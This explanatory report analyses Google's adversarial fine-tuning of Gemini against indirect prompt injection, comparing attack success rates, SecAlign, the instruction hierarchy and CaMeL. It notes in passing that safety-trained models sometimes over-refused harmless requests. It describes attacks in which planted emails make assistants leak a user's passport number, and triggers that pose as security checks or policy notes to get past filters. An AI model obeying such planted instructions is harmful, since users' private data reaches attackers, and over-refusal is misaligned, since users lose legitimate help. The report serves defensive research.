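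In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) included harmless requests that an attacking model had rewritten to look forbidden, and counted refusals as failures. When they left these tasks out, the model's average score on tests for unnecessary refusal fell from 0.95 to 0.83 (1 is best), and its helpfulness score in safety tests fell from 0.77 to 0.61.

Another problem is that RL often gives one score to a whole response. If Gemini wrote Lena a good summary and then also sent her passport number to the attacker, a single low score would discourage the summary along with the leak. Peng and colleagues compared this kind of scoring with a method that scores every token separately, using Alibaba's open model Qwen3.6-27B and an attack that trains a language model to defeat the target. Given ten attempts per example, the attack succeeded 97.9% of the time against the original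 model, 61.2% after RL with a single score, and 9.0% after training with a score for each token. Google's version of RL may have worked better or worse than the single-score RL in this comparison, since results depend heavily on the details of the reward.

### What Google held out for testing

Google split the data by the tool that the attack exploits, including the email tool in training but keeping the tool that changes calendar events for testing. Gemini could have learned only to avoid sending emails after reading them, in which case it could still leak a passport number by writing it into the description of a shared calendar event. The calendar tests show whether the defence carries over to an action that Gemini was never trained to refuse, and it hardly did against TAP.

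The researchers also used different conversations and secrets for training and testing. Otherwise, Gemini might withhold X4718263 in a test only because that number had appeared with a safe response in training.

The training and test data were not completely separate. No individual secret was used in both, but the same kind of secret, such as a passport number, could be. Google's list of tools in the training conversations also includes calendar access, so Gemini may have practised reading calendars even though no training attack used the tool that changes events. The three search methods that supplied the seeds for training also produced the test triggers. The researchers acknowledged that their training might protect against other kinds of attack, but called the amount of protection "unquantifiable".

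### What Google did not disclose

The white paper explains the procedure clearly but gives few quantities. Google's researchers mentioned "many thousands" of triggers but not the number of finished examples or their share of Gemini's training mixture. They did not break the examples down by tool, secret or style of attack, or report how many responses each filter rejected. For RL, they left out the reward, the algorithm, the amount of training and whether they generated new triggers as Gemini improved. *Gemini 2.5* refers readers to the white paper for details and provides none of this missing information.

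The paper does not report what share of the training mixture the adversarial examples made up, so another team trying to copy the method would have to guess. The share matters because ten thousand examples could dominate a small fine-tuning run but would have little influence among many millions of others.

Google also published no ablations, which are training runs that leave out one ingredient to measure its effect. Outside readers therefore cannot tell how much of the improvement came from SFT and how much from RL, or whether the User Instruction Classifier improved the data enough to justify using it.

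### SecAlign and the instruction hierarchy

SecAlign, the open method that Meta-SecAlign later revised, uses much simpler attacks. Each example starts with an ordinary request and some data, such as a request for a recipe and the name of a dish. The researchers insert an unrelated instruction into the data, such as a question about the origins of yoga. Each example has a good response, which gives the recipe, and a bad one, which answers the inserted question.

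SecAlign then trains the model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the good response more likely relative to the bad one while limiting how far the model moves from its starting point. Google's SFT data contain only good responses, so SecAlign's training shows the model more explicitly what to avoid. However, SecAlign's attacks are fixed and mild, whereas Google's come from searches designed to defeat Gemini.

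Experiments on open models have since provided some evidence that stronger training attacks help. Chen, Peng and colleagues noted that recent adaptive attacks defeated Meta-SecAlign more than 95% of the time. They blamed its weak training attacks and its use of DPO, which keeps the model close to the original's insecure behaviour on poisoned prompts. Their method searches for strong attacks during training and uses the original model's behaviour on the clean prompt as its reference. On AgentDojo, with 800 attempts allowed per task, the best attack succeeded 8.8% of the time against a Qwen model trained this way and 78.8% against the Meta-SecAlign version.

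They also wrote that nobody had previously reported success with adversarial training against prompt injection, using the term strictly to mean training that repeatedly attacks the latest version of the model. Google's training falls outside that definition because its SFT examples came from triggers gathered beforehand. Some of those triggers would have stopped being a challenge as Gemini learned to resist them, and a fixed set cannot supply harder ones.

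The instruction hierarchy, which OpenAI researchers proposed in 2024, is a more general approach that ranks instructions by their source. In the current version, the model provider's system message ranks first, followed by the developer, the user and then tool outputs, including retrieved emails. The model should follow a lower-ranked instruction only if it is compatible with those above it. The hierarchy also covers conflicts that Google's data did not address, such as a user trying to override a developer's rules.

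Guo and colleagues used RL to train GPT-5 Mini, a small OpenAI model, to follow this ranking. Most of the tasks were simple, such as keeping a PIN secret or including a particular word, so that a short program could grade the responses reliably. Throughout the training, another model attacked the latest version of GPT-5 Mini and revised its attempts when they failed. On an internal test of prompt injections, GPT-5 Mini resisted 44% of attacks before the training and 100% after it. Training on simple text tasks therefore also made the model more resistant when it worked as an assistant with tools, although the test used only static attacks.

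### Whether ordinary performance suffered

Google's researchers claimed that adversarial training made Gemini harder to attack "without noticeable degradations" on other tasks. Google DeepMind was slightly more cautious in its announcement, saying that the training did not significantly affect normal tasks. The main evidence is that the adversarially trained model, Gemini-2.5-Flash-Preview-04-17, scored 1392 on LMArena at launch, matching other leading models. LMArena users enter a prompt, compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site converts these votes into scores, and a 10-point lead means winning about 51% of comparisons.

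The model's high LMArena score doesn't rule out harm from the adversarial training. Gemini 2.5 improved on its predecessor in many ways at once, and those gains could easily have hidden a small loss. LMArena also mostly tests conversation, while any damage would most likely affect how the model uses tools and retrieved content. Google would need to compare two versions of the same model, trained with and without the adversarial data, and it published no such comparison. It may well have made one internally, since the researchers wrote that Google included their data in Gemini's training because it did no harm.

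Google also gave no figure for how often the trained model ignores legitimate instructions, though the researchers already had a test for part of this. To check other defences on Gemini 1.5, they had the model summarise 1,000 spam emails without triggers, using ten different prompts for each, and scored the quality of the 10,000 summaries. They reported no equivalent result for Gemini 2.5. According to *Gemini 2.5*, the new models were less likely than the 1.5 generation to refuse important requests, but the two generations also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adversarial fine-tuning.

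Earlier research gave reasons to expect that adversarial fine-tuning would cause some loss of performance on ordinary tasks. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2019), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues showed that a trade-off between robustness and accuracy is unavoidable in some settings. An image classifier can gain accuracy by using many faint patterns in a picture, but an attacker can easily alter them, so a classifier that resists the attacker can't rely on them.

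Instructions in retrieved content are often useful, as when a checkout page tells a customer to log in first, but attackers exploit an AI assistant's willingness to follow them. The assistant may be able to resist these attacks without becoming less useful if it considers whether an instruction helps with what the user asked for.

Measurements on other models show that the loss in performance depends on the details of the training. The figures below all measure performance without an attack. Those for the open models come from Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, and those for GPT-5 Mini come from Guo and colleagues.

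| Model | Training | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | SecAlign | General knowledge (MMLU) | 86.3% | 85.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | SecAlign | Tasks with tools (AgentDojo) | 59.8% | 6.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Meta-SecAlign | Tasks with tools (AgentDojo) | 59.8% | 84.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Meta-SecAlign | Web navigation (WASP) | 62.2% | 59.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Meta-SecAlign | Tasks with tools (AgentDojo) | 89.7% | 87.6% |
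| Llama 4 Scout | Meta-SecAlign | Tasks with tools (AgentDojo) | 56.7% | 54.6% |
| GPT-5 Mini | Instruction hierarchy | Science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 83% | 83% |
| GPT-5 Mini | Instruction hierarchy | Chat, wins against OpenAI's o1 | 71% | 66% |

A general-knowledge test can miss a large drop in a model's ability to complete tasks. After SecAlign training, Llama's score for general knowledge fell by half a percentage point, while the number of AgentDojo tasks it completed fell from 58 out of 97 to 6. One cause was that SecAlign had always placed the planted instruction at the end of the data, so the model learned to ignore whatever instruction came last. In AgentDojo, the last instruction was often the user's request, and the model gave no response. Placing about half of the planted instructions at the beginning of the data largely fixed this.

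With that change and responses from the model itself, Meta-SecAlign lost much less performance. On AgentDojo, Qwen3.6-27B and Llama 4 Scout each completed two fewer tasks, which could be chance. Llama 3.3 70B improved, apparently because the training stopped it from repeating function calls in a loop or failing to produce a valid one, though the researchers could not explain why. With more recent methods, Chen, Peng and colleagues found no noticeable loss on nine benchmarks, and Peng and colleagues reported that performance stayed within a few percentage points of the original. Careful training can therefore avoid a large loss, which makes Google's claim plausible.

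GPT-5 Mini's results are a reason not to assume that Gemini lost nothing. GPT-5 Mini's scores on science and mathematics held up, but it did slightly worse on people's preferences, which are closer to what LMArena measures. A fall from 71% to 66% of comparisons won would be about 40 points on a scale like LMArena's. Google's single score cannot rule out a loss of that size in Gemini.

The best available test of whether Gemini ignores helpful instructions was done outside Google. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents 60 tasks that an assistant can complete only by following at least one useful instruction in outside content, such as a step required by a website. Some defences that filter out suspicious content reduced success to almost zero because they could not distinguish these instructions from attacks. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had Google's adversarial training and no added defence,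 completed 31 of the 60 tasks when there was no attack, compared with 32 for GPT-4o and 36 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A model that had learned to ignore every instruction in outside content could not have completed these tasks, although Gemini 2.5 Pro might have completed a few more without adversarial training.

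## Attack success before and after, from Gemini 2.0 Flash to 2.5 Flash

Google measured the effect of adversarial fine-tuning by using the same attack methods against Gemini 2.0 Flash, which had not had this training, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had. The researchers ran Actor-Critic, Beam Search and TAP afresh against each model, so the attacks were adaptive. They tested the email tool, which the training attacks had exploited, and the calendar tool, which was held out from training.

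The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) that *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* reports for the best trigger from each search. The last two columns are calculated from the others.

| Tool | Search method | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Fall in percentage points | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email | TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% | 46.2 | 46% |
| Email | Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 25.4 | 38% |
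| Email | Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 70.6 | 94% |
| Calendar (held out) | TAP | 100% | 94.6% | 5.4 | 5% |
| Calendar (held out) | Actor-Critic | 96.8% | 59.6% | 37.2 | 38% |
| Calendar (held out) | Beam Search | 98.6% | 0% | 98.6 | 100% |

Every ASR fell, and five of the six fell by more than 25 percentage points, far more than sampling error could explain. The exception was TAP with the calendar tool. Its result amounts to a drop from 500 thefts to 473 in a test of 500 conversations, which would make almost no difference to users.

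TAP was also the most effective method against the trained model for both tools, so its ASR is the best guide to the danger. It fell by nearly half for email and hardly at all for the calendar. Press coverage could give a rosier impression, as SecurityWeek's *Google DeepMind Unveils Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* cited TAP's fall from 99.8% to 53.6% as an example of the improvement and did not mention the calendar result.

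### What the lower rates cost an attacker

Google DeepMind said that its goal was to make attacks harder and costlier, which can be measured by how many messages an attacker must send. An attacker who sends one trigger to many users needs, on average, 1/ASR messages for each stolen secret. That number rose from 1.0 to 1.9 for TAP's email trigger and from 1.00 to 1.06 for its calendar trigger. For Actor-Critic, it rose from 1.5 to 2.5 with email and from 1.0 to 1.7 with the calendar. Only Beam Search saw a large increase, to about 24 messages per secret with email, and it found no working trigger with the calendar.

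Sending twice as many emails costs very little, although each extra email gives a spam filter or suspicious recipient another chance to detect the attack. The attacker also pays for the search that finds the trigger, which cost less than 10 dollars for Gemini 2.0 Flash. If a search against Gemini 2.5 Flash cost ten times as much, or 100 dollars, and the attacker sent the result to 1,000 users in the situation Google tested, TAP's email trigger would steal about 536 secrets at 19 cents each, compared with about 1 cent each before. The attacker pays for the search only once, so its price would have to rise enormously to deter someone with many targets.

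### The average reduction of 47%

Google's researchers summarised these results as an average reduction in ASR of "approximately 47%". The figure is the mean of the six differences in percentage points:

$$\frac{46.2 + 25.4 + 70.6 + 5.4 + 37.2 + 98.6}{6} = 47.2$$

Google's "47%" would be clearer as "47 percentage points", because a reader may take it to mean that attacks succeeded 47% less often than before. The six relative falls average about 54%, so that reader would slightly underestimate the improvement.

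The choice of attacks has a larger effect on the average. Beam Search accounts for 169.2 of the 283.4 points in the sum, or about 60%. Without it, the mean fall is about 29 points. There is a good case for excluding it when judging the danger to users, because its triggers end in strings of nonsense that a simple filter can detect. A serious attacker would probably prefer one of the methods that produce ordinary language, which would also work better against the trained model.

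The drop is smaller still if we count only the best attack for each tool. The average of those two ASRs fell from 99.9% to 74.1%, or about 26 points. All of these averages are correct, but Google's gives equal weight to three attack methods that a real attacker would not use equally.

### Email compared with the calendar

The protection seems to have carried over only partly from the email tool to the calendar tool. For the two attack methods that write ordinary language, attack success fell by an average of about 36 points with email and 21 points with the calendar. If Gemini had learned a general rule about instructions in retrieved content, it should resist attacks on both tools about equally well.

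However, TAP's ASR fell more with email (46 points) than with the calendar (5), while Actor-Critic's fell more with the calendar (37) than with email (25). In relative terms, Actor-Critic's ASR fell by 38% with both tools, as one would expect if the protection had carried over completely. The whole gap between the 36-point and 21-point drops comes from TAP.

TAP's result has at least two possible explanations. Gemini may have learned something specific to sending emails, which TAP could avoid by asking for a different action. Or the calendar scenario may be easier to attack, since all three methods succeeded more often with it on Gemini 2.0 Flash. Actor-Critic, for example, had an ASR of 96.8% with the calendar and 66.2% with email before adversarial fine-tuning. Google could have separated these explanations by also training a model on calendar attacks and holding out email, but it published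 no such test.

A ceiling effect also complicates the comparison, because the ASR doesn't measure how strongly a trigger works once it works in every conversation. If Gemini 2.0 Flash gave the malicious call a probability of 99.99% in each conversation and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave it 95%, the training would have made the attack 500 times as likely to fail, yet the ASR would have fallen by only about 5 points. That could mean the training had begun to work on calendar attacks, but the user would still lose the secret 95% of the time.

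### A static test with a much better result

The researchers also ran a static test with 1,799 prompts and five tools that were not in the training attacks. The attack success rate was 92% on Gemini 2.0 and 18% on Gemini 2.5.

With the calendar tool, which was also outside the training attacks, TAP still found a trigger that worked 94.6% of the time. Judged by the static test alone, the training would seem to have generalised very well to unfamiliar tools, but Google's researchers noted that relying on that test would have misled them.

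A static prompt that Gemini 2.5 resists counts as a failure, whereas TAP keeps the most promising attempts and rewrites them. A collection that starts with a 92% success rate on one model also consists almost entirely of attacks that suit that model. Some would probably stop working on any successor that responded to text a little differently, even without security training.

The static result is still a useful measure of protection against people who copy attacks from the internet and send them unchanged. Such people may well be more common than attackers who run their own searches. Gemini 2.5 would be a much harder target for people using copied attacks, although almost one in five ready-made attacks would still work.

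Other defences have shown even larger gaps between the two kinds of test. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which had an ASR near zero in their original evaluations. They chose and tuned an attack for each defence, and reached an ASR above 90% against most of them. The group included researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic.

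One of the 12 was Meta-SecAlign, an openly published training method that uses simple planted instructions. Its reported ASR on the static attacks in AgentDojo was 2%, which Nasr and colleagues raised to 96% by having a language model repeatedly alter the most successful attacks. They concluded that training on a fixed set of attacks does not generalise. They also concluded, mainly from work on image recognition, that only training which searches for new attacks as the model changes has produced meaningful robustness. Google's supervised training used triggers gathered beforehand, so its large improvement against static attacks and weak result on the calendar task fit the same pattern.

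### When a low score means that the search failed

Adaptive tests can mislead too. A trigger that works on 94.6% of conversations proves that the model is vulnerable to it, but a low ASR could mean either that no good trigger exists or that the search failed to find one.

Image recognition researchers ran into this problem years earlier. An attack on an image classifier usually follows the gradient, a calculation that shows how a small change to each pixel would affect the network's error. Some defences make the gradient useless to the attacker, but altered pictures that fool the network still exist. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner found this effect, which they called "obfuscated gradients", in seven of nine defences from a leading machine learning conference. They also developed ways to attack such defences.

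Google's three searches use a score, rather than gradients, to identify which changes to a trigger are improvements. A defence can make that score uninformative. Beam Search, for example, builds a trigger through many small gains. If training lowered the trigger's starting chance of success from one in ten thousand to one in a hundred million, the search would need about twice as many gains to reach a high ASR. A search with a fixed budget might stop halfway and yield an ASR near zero, even though a longer search could have found a working trigger.

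The white paper gives a clear example of this from Google's tests of other defences on Gemini 2.0, which included a classifier that checks retrieved data for signs of an attack. Actor-Critic triggers prepared without the classifier had an ASR of 68.2% against it, but when Actor-Critic adapted to the classifier, the ASR was only 5.0%. An adaptive attacker can't do worse than a static one, because they could always send the old trigger. The 5.0% therefore measures how poorly the search worked against the classifier, and a real attacker could reach an ASR of at least 68.2%.

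This may have happened fairly often. According to SecurityWeek, adaptive attacks raised the ASR in 16 of the 24 cases Google tested on Gemini 2.0. In the other eight, adapting to the defence did not help the attacker. The defence may have worked in some of those cases, but a researcher cannot tell from the adaptive score alone. Reporting the higher of the static and adaptive results is safer.

The same doubt applies to the calendar results for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Beam Search scored 0% and Actor-Critic 59.6%, but TAP scored 94.6%, so a far better trigger existed. The low Beam Search score may well mean that Gemini had become good at ignoring requests followed by nonsense, which would be an improvement against that style of attack, but it doesn't measure how safe the calendar tool is in general. TAP's 53.6% with email is also a lower limit on attack success, since a stronger search might have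 found a better trigger.

Google said it made its automated attacks as strong as possible because weak ones reveal little about how susceptible a system is. But people can still outperform automated searches. Nasr and colleagues held an online competition with more than 500 participants and compared their results with those of an automated search on a selection of scenarios and defences. The search succeeded in 69% of the scenarios, while the participants together succeeded in all of them. The comparison favours the participants because only one of them had to find an attack in each scenario, but real attackers have the same advantage.

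### What else changed between the two models

Adversarial fine-tuning was only one of many changes between Gemini 2.0 Flash and 2.5 Flash. The newer model also had different training data and methods, and it could reason at length before responding. Any of these changes might affect how it handles a suspicious email. The table therefore shows how much more resistant 2.5 Flash was, but not how much of the difference came from adversarial fine-tuning.

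The table could overstate the effect of adversarial fine-tuning, because better general training might have made Gemini 2.5 Flash more resistant even without it. It could also understate the effect, because a more capable model may be better at following the elaborate stories that TAP generates. In that case, the ASR might have stayed near 100% without the fine-tuning.

Comparing email with the held-out calendar tool is a rough way to separate the two. General improvements should help about equally with both tools, so any extra fall in ASR with email probably comes from the email attacks in the training data. For TAP, the extra fall was 40.8 points (46.2 minus 5.4). For Actor-Critic it was −11.8, because the ASR fell more with the calendar. The average is 14.5 points, but two results with opposite signs are too few for a reliable estimate. The comparison also misses any part of the training's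 effect that carried over to the calendar, which is the part Google most wanted.

Google has not published results for the same model trained with and without the adversarial examples. Gavish did describe the company running simulated attacks on Gmail, Docs and other Workspace apps with and without a particular defence to measure its effect. The published comparison may use two model generations because training a large model twice is much harder than switching off a filter.

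### Adding the Warning defence

Google's researchers then tested whether adversarial fine-tuning would work better when combined with the Warning defence, which follows the retrieved content with an instruction not to reveal private information. They ran the test on the hardest case, TAP with the calendar tool.

| Model | Without the warning | With the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 100% | 10.8% |
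| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.6% | 6.2% |

The combination was the most secure of the four, but in this scenario the warning, a single added instruction, accounted for most of the reduction in ASR. It lowered the ASR by 89.2 points on the older model and 88.4 on the newer one. Moving to the adversarially trained model lowered it by 5.4 points without the warning and 4.6 with it.

With the warning in place, ASR fell from 10.8% on the older model to 6.2% on the newer one, a 43% reduction. Without the warning, it fell from 100% to 94.6%, a reduction of only about 5%. If the warning and the new model had worked independently, ASR with both would have been about 10.2% (94.6% × 10.8%). The actual figure was lower, so Gemini 2.5 Flash may have been more responsive to the warning. This could be because it had learned from responses that the warning originally produced, or because it was better at following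 instructions. With 500 conversations, the 4.6-point drop from 10.8% to 6.2% has a margin of error of about 3.4 points, so it is probably real but could be quite small.

The white paper does not make clear whether TAP adapted its triggers to the combination. If the researchers reused triggers from the test without the warning, 6.2% is a static result and may be much too low. Prompt sandwiching, a similar defence, repeats the user's request after the retrieved content so that the model keeps following it. Nasr and colleagues measured an ASR as low as 1% for it with AgentDojo's static attacks, but above 95% with their adaptive search. One successful trigger presented the attacker's actions as a security check that the assistant had to complete before it could do what the user wanted. Repeating the user's request does not help against such a trigger, because the assistant treats the attacker's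 actions as part of the request.

The Warning defence might hold up better because it forbids the disclosure itself and does not depend on the model detecting a conflict between two tasks. An attacker would have to get the model to treat the disclosure as something else, or as approved by the user. That sounds harder, though TAP is good at generating arguments of this kind.

The bigger problem with the warning is that it forbids things users want, such as sending a passport number to a hotel. A model that obeys it strictly would refuse these requests. To make an exception, the model would have to judge whether the user or the email asked for the disclosure, which is the original problem.

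Google's test could not detect this drawback because the attack success rate measures only leaks. The warning also has to name what it protects. An instruction about private information would not stop a planted email from getting the assistant to delete a file or accept a meeting. Adding a warning for every possible harm would make the assistant hesitate over ordinary requests.

The gentler reminder in Google's products avoids much of this because it does not ban a type of action. But it focuses on the user's task, so it is more like prompt sandwiching than like the warning in the table. The 6.2% figure therefore cannot be used to estimate how well Google's products resist the same attack.

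### Why Google wants several layers of defence

Google's researchers concluded that adversarial training is necessary but not sufficient. The calendar result alone shows that it is not sufficient, because a company could not responsibly give an assistant access to private data and outside messages if its only protection left a 94.6% chance of theft with the most effective known trigger.

The argument that adversarial fine-tuning is necessary is less direct. Google DeepMind called it crucial to improve the model's own ability to recognise and disregard malicious instructions, alongside any outside safeguards. One reason is that the model often has to use the text that contains the attack. A filter can remove an entire email, but only the model can write a good summary of one that is partly genuine and partly hostile. A resistant model also protects developers who build assistants on Gemini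 and may not add safeguards. Where other safeguards exist, it leaves them fewer attacks to stop.

The usual argument for layered defenses assumes that the layers fail independently. Under that assumption, if the model stops half of all attacks and a filter stops 90%, only 5% get past both. An adaptive attacker undermines this assumption by searching for triggers that defeat the whole system at once. Nasr and colleagues attacked four prompt-injection filters, using each filter's confidence score to guide their search. They reached an ASR above 90% against three of them, including Google's Model Armor in a test with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 71% against the fourth. Many of the successful triggers looked harmless, such as a note claiming that company policy required the assistant to delete a temporary file whenever it rescheduled a meeting. A filter that blocked such notes would also block many legitimate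 ones.

They still considered filters worth having because they stop simpler attacks using few resources. Google's researchers take a similar view. They expect the combination of defences to make attacks harder and push attackers towards methods that are easier to detect, but they don't claim it will stop everyone. The searches by Nasr and colleagues suggest that adding more layers of the same kind helps only a little. If every layer is a language model or classifier that judges the text, one well-written message may get past them all.

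Some of Google's layers of defence do not depend on a model's judgement. The assistant must ask for the user's confirmation before risky actions, such as deleting a calendar event. An attacker cannot give that confirmation through a planted email, however persuasive it is, although the user might approve the action without reading the details. Gavish described other rules of this kind, including policies on which tools the assistant may use one after another. Such a rule could, for example, require confirmation before the assistant sends an email after reading one from a stranger. When a new attack appears, Google can change these rules through a simple configuration update, which is much faster than retraining a model.

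### CaMeL and protection by design

CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), a design that Google DeepMind researchers and colleagues proposed in 2025, takes rules like these much further. Adversarial fine-tuning is meant to make the model ignore instructions in an email, whereas CaMeL keeps the email away from the model that decides what to do.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes how CaMeL divides work between two language models. The planning model sees the user's request and descriptions of the tools, and writes a short program to carry out the request. A quarantined model reads outside content and extracts or summarises information, but cannot use tools. A separate piece of software, the interpreter, runs the program and passes information between the steps.

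For a user who wants a summary of the latest email, the program would have three steps:

1. Fetch the latest email.
2. Give it to the quarantined model with the instruction to summarise it.
3. Show the summary to the user.

Suppose the email contains TAP's best trigger. The trigger may work on the quarantined model and make it write that it is essential to send the passport number to a certain address. The number still isn't sent, because the program has no step that sends an email and the planning model never receives the trigger. The protection is the same whether the trigger would work on Gemini 5% or 95% of the time. Security researchers call this property control-flow integrity, meaning that outside text cannot add actions to the plan.

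An attacker can do more when the plan already includes an action they can exploit. Suppose the user asks the assistant to send their passport number to the address in the hotel's latest email. The program contains a step that sends the number, and a forged email could supply the attacker's address. To prevent this, CaMeL labels every value with where it came from and who may read it (*CaMeLoT*, 2026). Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these labels against a security policy, which allows or denies the call. A policy might refuse to send a passport number to an address that came from an email. The developer has to write these policies, and here too a strict one may block what the user wants.

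Peters-Gill and colleagues measured how much this design helps Gemini 2.5 Pro, using a version of AgentDojo in which one assistant delegates tasks to several others. The planted instructions worked in 24.6% of 949 tests without CaMeL and in 0.4% with CaMeL in each assistant. The tests used the benchmark's own attacks rather than adaptive ones, so the figures are not comparable with Google's. More importantly, the researchers could trace every remaining success to one specific fault.

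The fault arose when one assistant passed information to another. In one demonstration, a user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague on Slack, a workplace messaging service. The applicant database contained a planted instruction. The coordinating assistant correctly treated the database text as untrusted, but then pasted its summary into a request to the assistant that sends messages. That assistant treated the whole request as coming from its user, so it also emailed the applicants' details to the attacker. When the researchers made the assistants pass instructions and data separately, the ASR on the benchmark fell to 0.0%.

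Peters-Gill and colleagues also found that, on a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL reduced the share of tasks completed by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest. Most failures happened because the planning model had to settle on a plan before seeing any data. An ordinary assistant that opens a file and finds it needs another can fetch it, but an assistant using CaMeL can do so only if its program already provides for that.

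Some tasks do not fit the design. If the user asks the assistant to follow the steps in a colleague's email, the necessary actions are in untrusted text that the planning model cannot see. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) calls this a fundamental limitation of such systems. The paper adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking, which requires the planner to write out in advance what to do in many possible situations. The adapted system kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models.

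They also demonstrated an attack that control-flow integrity does not prevent. A plan for browsing the web might include a step to close any cookie notice, and an attacker can place a fake notice inside an advertisement. The agent then follows its plan correctly and clicks on the attacker's link. A policy that checks tool calls is hard to write because the same click might close a notice, delete a file or open a malicious website, depending on what is on the screen.

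A model that recognises attacks for itself would still be valuable here. *INFUSE* (2026) provides some evidence from agents that work by typing commands into a computer. It tested a simplified gate, based on CaMeL's principle, that checked commands against a policy derived only from the user's request. The gate did not measurably reduce the ASR, whereas Meta-SecAlign's training did. *INFUSE* limits this conclusion to its own adaptation, which left out most of CaMeL, so the result is not a fair test of the original. It does show that borrowing only part of CaMeL's structure may not provide the same protection.

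Google has used some of these ideas in Chrome, where Gemini can act on web pages for the user. Google describes a separate model, the User Alignment Critic, that checks the agent's outputs and is based partly on CaMeL. Unlike CaMeL's planner, the main model in Chrome still reads web page content when deciding what to do next. Google acknowledges that this leaves the main model inherently vulnerable to indirect prompt injection, and also trains it on known attacks.

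## What Google reported across versions, from Gemini 1.5 to Gemini 4

Google ran the email test that showed attack success falling from Gemini 2.0 Flash to 2.5 Flash on six models in all, from the 1.5 generation to 2.5 Pro, the larger of the two main 2.5 models. Its later public reporting took other forms. For Gemini 3 Pro, Google addressed the subject in a phrase in a launch post. For Gemini 4 Argon, released in October 2026, it included the model in a table of comparisons with other companies' models.

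### Six models in one test

The results for the first six models are in *Gemini 2.5*, the technical report on that generation. They all come from the passport-number email scenario, with 500 held-out conversations per test. The report gives the attack success rate (ASR) for four models and the difference from the 1.5 model of the same type, from which the 1.5 models' rates can be calculated. For instance, TAP's rate against 2.5 Pro was 30.8%, 57.0 points lower than against 1.5 Pro, so the rate against 1.5 Pro must have been 87.8%. Three of the four models are compared with 1.5 Flash, and all three comparisons give the same 1.5 Flash rate for each search method.

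| Model | Adversarial fine-tuning | Actor-Critic | Beam Search | TAP | Highest of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No | 96.2% | 84.4% | 82.2% | 96.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | No | 98.2% | 99.4% | 87.8% | 99.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | No | 52.0% | 75.4% | 64.8% | 75.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | No | 68.0% | 67.2% | 98.4% | 98.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Yes | 40.8% | 4.2% | 53.6% | 53.6% |
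| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | 61.4% | 63.8% | 30.8% | 63.8% |

The most effective attack on each of the two trained models succeeded less often than the most effective attack on any of the four untrained ones. The margin was narrow in one case, with the best attack on 2.5 Pro succeeding only 11.6 percentage points less often than the best attack on 2.0 Flash-Lite, a small, cheap model without the training. Google attributed the lower success rates of Actor-Critic and TAP against Flash-Lite to the model's limited capability, not to greater resistance.

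The differences that Google reports with a percent sign are in percentage points. For example, Google wrote that TAP's ASR rose by 16.2% between 1.5 Flash and 2.0 Flash. It rose from 82.2% to 98.4%, which is 16.2 points, or about 20% in relative terms.

### How much changed without the training

The 2.0 models are useful here because they show how far the rates can move between generations when nobody has trained the model against injections. The changes were large:

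| Search method | 1.5 Flash to 2.0 Flash (no adversarial fine-tuning) | 2.0 Flash to 2.5 Flash (fine-tuning added) |
|---|---|---|
| Actor-Critic | −28.2 points | −27.2 points |
| Beam Search | −17.2 points | −63.0 points |
| TAP | +16.2 points | −44.8 points |

Google credited adversarial training for the 2.5 models' greater resistance. That explanation is reasonable for Beam Search and TAP, because no drop in ASR in the previous generation came close to theirs. It is less convincing for Actor-Critic, whose ASR had already dropped by about as much one generation earlier, so some of its latest 27-point drop might well have happened without adversarial training.

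Part of the earlier improvement may also have come from refusing more requests rather than recognising attacks, because a refusal counts as secure in the injection test. According to *Gemini 2.5*, the 2.0 models refused too many harmless requests, and 2.0 Flash did 13.2% worse than 1.5 Flash on a measure of helpfulness and instruction following. But in a separate automated test, in which other Gemini models tried to provoke bad responses, 2.0 Flash had slightly fewer helpfulness failures than 1.5 Flash (8.1% against 9.5%). Both helpfulness tests used ordinary and borderline requests, not poisoned emails.

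The same concern applies less to the 2.5 models. Their lower ASRs are unlikely to be a side effect of a general tendency to refuse, because on the first measure 2.5 Flash did 13.6% better than 1.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro did 14.8% better than 1.5 Pro.

The size of the reported improvement also depends on the baseline. The technical report compares the 2.5 models with the 1.5 generation, while *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* compares 2.5 Flash with 2.0 Flash. The drop in TAP's success rate is smaller in the technical report (28.6 points against 46.2) because TAP worked better on 2.0 Flash than on 1.5 Flash. The drop in Actor-Critic's success rate is larger there (55.4 points against 25.4). Neither baseline is wrong, but anyone who quotes one of these figures ought to name the baseline.

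### Two sets of figures for Gemini 2.0 Flash

The two documents also disagree slightly about 2.0 Flash. The white paper gives 66.2% for Actor-Critic, 74.8% for Beam Search and 99.8% for TAP with the email tool, while the technical report gives 68.0%, 67.2% and 98.4%. An article that cites either 99.8% or 98.4% for TAP can therefore be quoting Google correctly.

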